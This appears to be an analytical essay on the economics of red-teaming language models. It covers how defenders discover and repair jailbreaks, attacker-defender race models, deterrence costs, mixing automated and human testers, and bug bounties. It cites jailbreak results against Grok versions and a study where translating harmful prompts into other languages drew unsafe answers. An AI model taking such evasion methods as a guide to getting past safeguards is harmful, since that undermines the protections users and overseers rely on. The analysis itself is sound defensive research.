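Suppose N different attacks work against a system, and the defender tests it in rounds. In each round, the defender has a probability of at least ε of finding any attack that still works. Once the defender finds an attack, a repair stops it by the next round, and later updates never undo the repair.

Each attack then has at most a 1 − ε chance of surviving a round, so the chance that any of the N attacks still works after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. This bound goes to zero as t grows, so the defender eventually clears the whole set, in at most N/ε rounds on average. The N/ε bound is very loose. With 1,000 attacks and ε = 1%, it is 100,000 rounds, but capping the bound on each round's chance at 1 and then adding them up gives fewer than 800.

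The value of ε has to hold for every attack, so the effort required depends on the attack that is hardest to find. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied tools that test software with huge numbers of partly random inputs. Across almost 300 open-source programs, doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs, but finding each additional bug in the same time took exponentially more machines. One would expect this if, for example, each bug were a tenth as likely to turn up as the one before. Language models differ from ordinary software, but their chances of giving a harmful answer also vary by orders of magnitude between requests, so the last few attacks may take more effort to find than all the others together.

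The defender will eventually find an attack even if its chance of doing so falls over time, as long as the chances in all future rounds add up to infinity. Chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that the defender never finds the attack.

### New attacks and broader repairs

The set of possible attacks grows when a developer adds tools or allows longer conversations. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defender still stops every attack eventually if the defender always has some fixed chance of finding each one. However, there may always be some attack that works. Suppose two new attacks appear each round and the defender has a 1% chance per round of finding each one. An attack then lasts 100 rounds on average, so about 200 attacks will work at any given time.

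Repairs that stop a whole family of related attacks can greatly reduce the number of tests a defender needs. Suppose 1,000 attacks fall into 10 families of 100, and the defender tests one attack per round, chosen at random. Repairing all the attacks one at a time takes about 7,500 rounds on average, because towards the end most tests hit attacks that no longer work. If each repair stops a whole family, the average is about 29 rounds, or 59 if only half the repairs succeed. A family that the defender rarely tests can still go unrepaired for a long time, however large it is.

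It is hard to predict how broadly a repair will protect a model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which gives the full results of FAR.AI's jailbreak tests, compares two versions of Grok. Expert-designed attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. The developer's changes seem to have protected only biology.

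Further training can also undo repairs by weakening a model's earlier safety training. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing list of known attacks and another of harmless requests. The developer would reject any update to its filter that let through a listed attack or blocked a listed harmless request.

### Testers with different blind spots

Companies learn about weaknesses from automated tests, human testers and reports of incidents. If a share α_k of rounds goes to method k, which finds attack x with probability p_k(x), the chance of finding x in a round is

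Σ α_k · p_k(x)

Suppose automated tests have a 5% chance of finding attack 1 but can't find attack 2, while human testers have a 1% chance of finding either.

| Share of rounds for automated tests | Average wait to find attack 1 | Average wait to find attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 rounds | Never found |
| 90% | 22 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
| 50% | 33 rounds | 200 rounds |

Reducing automation from 90% to 50% delays the first discovery by 11 rounds but makes the second happen 800 rounds sooner. A defender who measured only the number of attacks found per round would still prefer full automation at first.

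*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts at 30 security challenges. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, against 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Some of this difference probably reflects skill and persistence, because people chose their own method and the researchers treated a large number of requests as a sign of automation.

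In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) argues that automated tests can search a list of harms thoroughly but can't detect that a harm is missing from the list. In a small experiment, an open model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English. When software translated the prompts into five other languages, the model gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375. Another model labelled the answers, and some of the 35 may be mislabelled. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) notes that AI testers may also share the blind spots of the models they test.

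Incident reports can reveal attacks that no tester thought of, but only after the first harm. They are also incomplete. Gaikwad points out that incident databases rely mostly on English-language news.

### A race to find one weakness

In Majumdar and Chavan's game, the defender and one attacker both search for a single weakness. The defender finds it at rate m. The attacker chooses an amount of effort, a, and finds it at rate ra, where r measures skill. The waiting times are exponential, so neither side's chance of finding the weakness in the next moment depends on how long it has already searched. The attacker therefore finds the weakness first with probability ra/(ra + m).

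If the defender wins, it closes the weakness and no harm follows. If the attacker wins, the system stays compromised until the defender repairs it, which takes 1/μ on average, where μ is the repair rate. The attacker gains v per unit of time during the compromise and pays c in advance for each unit of effort. The attacker's expected payoff is

(v/μ) · ra/(ra + m) − ca

Each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of winning, so the attacker stops where the next unit would gain less than c. The best effort is

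a* = (1/r) · (√(θm/μ) − m), with θ = vr/c

or zero if this is negative. Here θ measures how strong the attacker's incentive is. It is high when success is valuable, the attacker is skilled or effort is cheap. Putting a* into the formula for winning the race gives the probability of compromise:

p* = 1 − √(mμ/θ)

Once mμ reaches θ, this is zero and the attacker doesn't search. In the uplift model, by contrast, safeguards slow attackers down but never make them give up.

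The attacker's effort is a poor guide to how well the defence works. With θ = 4 and r = μ = 1, raising m from 0.25 to 1 increases the attacker's best effort from 0.75 to 1, because the attacker has to search harder to win. The probability of compromise still falls, from 75% to 50%. A company that sees more attacks after improving its testing may therefore be safer than before.

### When deterrence is worth the money

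The defender chooses m and μ before the attacker chooses a. Suppose for now that μ is fixed. The defender starts with a discovery rate of m_0, pays κ for each extra unit and loses L per unit of time while the system is compromised. It chooses m to minimise

κ(m − m_0) + (L/μ) · p*

The table uses Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative values, θ = 4, L = 8 and m_0 = μ = 1, which don't come from data on real attacks.

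| Price of discovery, κ | Best m | Probability of compromise | Spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 1 | 50% | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 33% | 1.17 | 2.67 | 3.83 |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

When the price of discovery, κ, is above 2, the defender buys none and accepts the risk. Between 1 and 2, the defender buys some, but the attacker keeps searching. At 1 or below, the defender buys exactly enough to deter the attacker. In general, buying enough discovery to deter the attacker is worthwhile when κ is at most L/(2θ), where L is the harm the attacker does and θ is the strength of the attacker's incentive. An attacker with a stronger incentive is therefore harder to deter and less worth deterring, unless that attacker does proportionately more harm.

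A defender that can also buy faster repair may fund discovery, repair, both or neither. Starting from m = μ = 1, it can reach mμ = 4 with three extra units of discovery alone, or with one extra unit each of discovery and repair. In this example, the first small increase in μ reduces the expected loss three times as fast as the same increase in m, because faster repair both shortens compromises and discourages the attacker.

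This advantage depends on harm building up while the weakness stays open, as it might when a scam operation uses a jailbreak every day. If the attacker needs only one dangerous answer, a repair comes too late to reduce the harm or the attacker's gain, so only discovery can deter the attacker. The game also leaves out the spread of attacks from one person to another, which is another reason to repair quickly. It leaves out the burden that repairs place on legitimate users as well.

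### Faster repair and the probability of compromise

According to the paper's abstract, faster repair can shorten compromises without making them less likely. This is consistent with the formula for p*, in which a higher μ reduces the probability of compromise if m is held fixed, because the abstract's claim applies when the defender can change both μ and m.

When repair becomes cheaper, the defender buys more of it and saves money on discovery. The benefit of a little more discovery depends only on the product mμ, so if the price of discovery stays the same, the best value of mμ does too. As long as the defender is buying some of both and the attacker is still active, the probability of compromise is

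p* = 1 − L/(2κθ)

which doesn't contain the price of repair. The table uses the same example with κ = 1.5.

| Price of repair | m | μ | mμ | Probability of compromise | Average length of a compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.54 | 1.15 | 1.78 | 33% | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 1.78 | 33% | 0.61 |
| 2, with m kept at 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.63 | 2.51 | 21% | 0.61 |

A defender who wants fewer compromises as well as shorter ones has to keep its testing budget when repair gets cheaper. In this example, keeping the budget would cost more than it saved, but that would change if a compromise did harm that didn't depend on how long it lasted.

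### Attackers with different incentives

The game has one attacker, and if a company faces many, using their average θ would hide the differences between them. Suppose that mμ = 4 and each opportunity goes to one of three types of attacker, with θ equal to 1, 9 and 100. The first type is deterred. The second succeeds with probability 1 − √(4/9), or 1/3, and the third with probability 1 − √(4/100), or 0.8.

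If the three types have 90%, 9% and 1% of the opportunities, the average θ is 2.71. This is below 4, so the average attacker appears to be fully deterred. In fact, the proportion of opportunities that end in compromise is

0.09 × 1/3 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 3.8%

The error can also go the other way. If each type has a third of the opportunities, the average θ is 36.7, which gives a probability of 0.67, but the true probability is 0.38. The probability is zero until θ passes 4, then rises steeply and levels off. Using the average θ can therefore understate the risk from a few strong attackers among many weak ones, or make a whole population look as dangerous as its strongest members. As with delays in the uplift model, the defender should calculate the probability for each type and average those, instead of averaging θ first.

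The next table shows what a stronger defence would achieve with the 90%, 9% and 1% shares, if discovery and repair cost the same and the defender buys equal amounts.

| m and μ | Compromises by second type, per 1,000 opportunities | Compromises by third type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 60 | 9 | 69 |
| 2 each | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| 3 each | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from 2 each to 3 each takes two extra units and prevents 31 compromises. Preventing the last 7 takes another 14 units. Whether those 14 units are worthwhile depends on how much harm the third type does. If its compromises were 100 times as harmful as the others, moving from 2 each to 3 each would reduce total harm only from 830 to 700, and the last 14 units would remove the remaining 700.

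### Choosing a mix of testers

The game combines automated and human testing into the single rate m, so the defender should buy whichever is cheaper per unit. This conflicts with the earlier example, in which automated tests never find attack 2. The difference matters because finding a weakness helps the defender in the race only if the attacker would have used it. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites measurements of how often two groups independently find the same software flaw. In one dataset, the overlap was below 1% within 90 days and about 40% over 14 years.

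More testers usually find more flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Each researcher found a limited number of flaws in any one programme, but programmes with twice as many researchers received slightly more than twice as many reports. The paper recommends recruiting new researchers over keeping those who have already done well. However, the pattern may arise partly because programmes with more flaws attract more researchers.

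In *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing*, a 2025 study of software testing, nine AI testers played different roles, such as a malicious user or an accessibility tester. Only about 12% of the bugs were found by more than one role. This low overlap is evidence for using different roles only if nine testers in the same role would have overlapped more.

More skilled attackers don't necessarily find more varied weaknesses. In FAR.AI's tests on Grok 4.5, 385 of 500 expert-designed attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 63 of 1,000 random combinations of the same techniques. But the experts did best on the same models and subjects as the random search (rank correlation 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts exploited the same weak points more effectively. A company that wants to find other weaknesses may need people with other backgrounds. One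 company in *Organization Matters* recruits unusually aggressive users to work alongside its professional red team.

A model of the immune system offers a way to choose the proportions. Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2014), in *How a well-adapted immune system is organized*, ask how a body should divide a limited number of immune cells among many possible infections. Applied to a red team, Q_a is the share of attacks of type a and P_a is the share of testers who specialise in it. If the company picks testers at random, it needs 1/P_a picks on average to get the right specialist. If harm grows in proportion to this wait, the average harm is

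Σ Q_a / P_a

which is lowest when P_a is proportional to the square root of Q_a. For attacks with shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, the best team has about 70%, 22% and 7% of its testers on each type, and the average wait is 1.8 picks. Matching the attackers' shares exactly gives an average of 3, and so does dividing the testers equally. If some attacks are more harmful, the defender multiplies each Q_a by the harm before taking the square root.

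The square-root rule assumes that attackers don't respond to the mix. If they all switched to the rarest type of attack, the wait would be 13.5 picks under this rule but still 3 with equal shares. A defender that expects attackers to learn where its testers are weak should therefore move towards equal shares.

Testers can also recognise attacks outside their speciality. Suppose five equally common types of attack lie in a row, and each tester recognises one type every time and its neighbours half the time. A team divided equally among all five specialities needs 2.83 picks on average. A team with only the second and fourth specialities needs 2.80, and the best possible mix needs about 2.7. Without any overlap, the best team would need 5. A few broad types of tester can therefore cover many types of attack. However, Mayer and colleagues find that too much breadth makes a defence less effective,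 because some of its ability goes to threats that rarely occur.

*A Model for Multi-Agent Heterogeneous Interaction Problems* (Hsu, Haile and Chaudhari, 2022) applies the same model to teams of attackers and defenders. In simulations, harm stayed close to the minimum even when the defenders misjudged the mix of attackers, because each type of defender could also handle similar attacks. The model's predictions failed once attackers outnumbered defenders by more than about three to one. Real red teams would have to measure how much their testers' abilities overlap, which the simulations took as known.

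The defenders in this model can approach the best mix of types without central planning if they compete for successes. A type becomes more common when it recognises attacks that few others can, and less common when others can easily duplicate its successes. Bug bounties create a similar incentive by paying only the first person to report a flaw, but the company has to check every report. Many platforms now demand deposits or working demonstrations to discourage poor AI-generated reports.

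Oyama and colleagues model how such rules affect a race between honest experts and attackers. The rules discourage experts but not attackers, who never use the platform. In an illustrative numerical example, stricter rules reduce the number of experts from about 26 to 9. If checking reports costs almost nothing, the company's total cost rises from 13.1 to 14.3, because attackers win more races. If checking is expensive enough, the company saves money overall. But a company that can adjust its bounty never gains from the stricter rules in this example, because it could get fewer reports by paying less.
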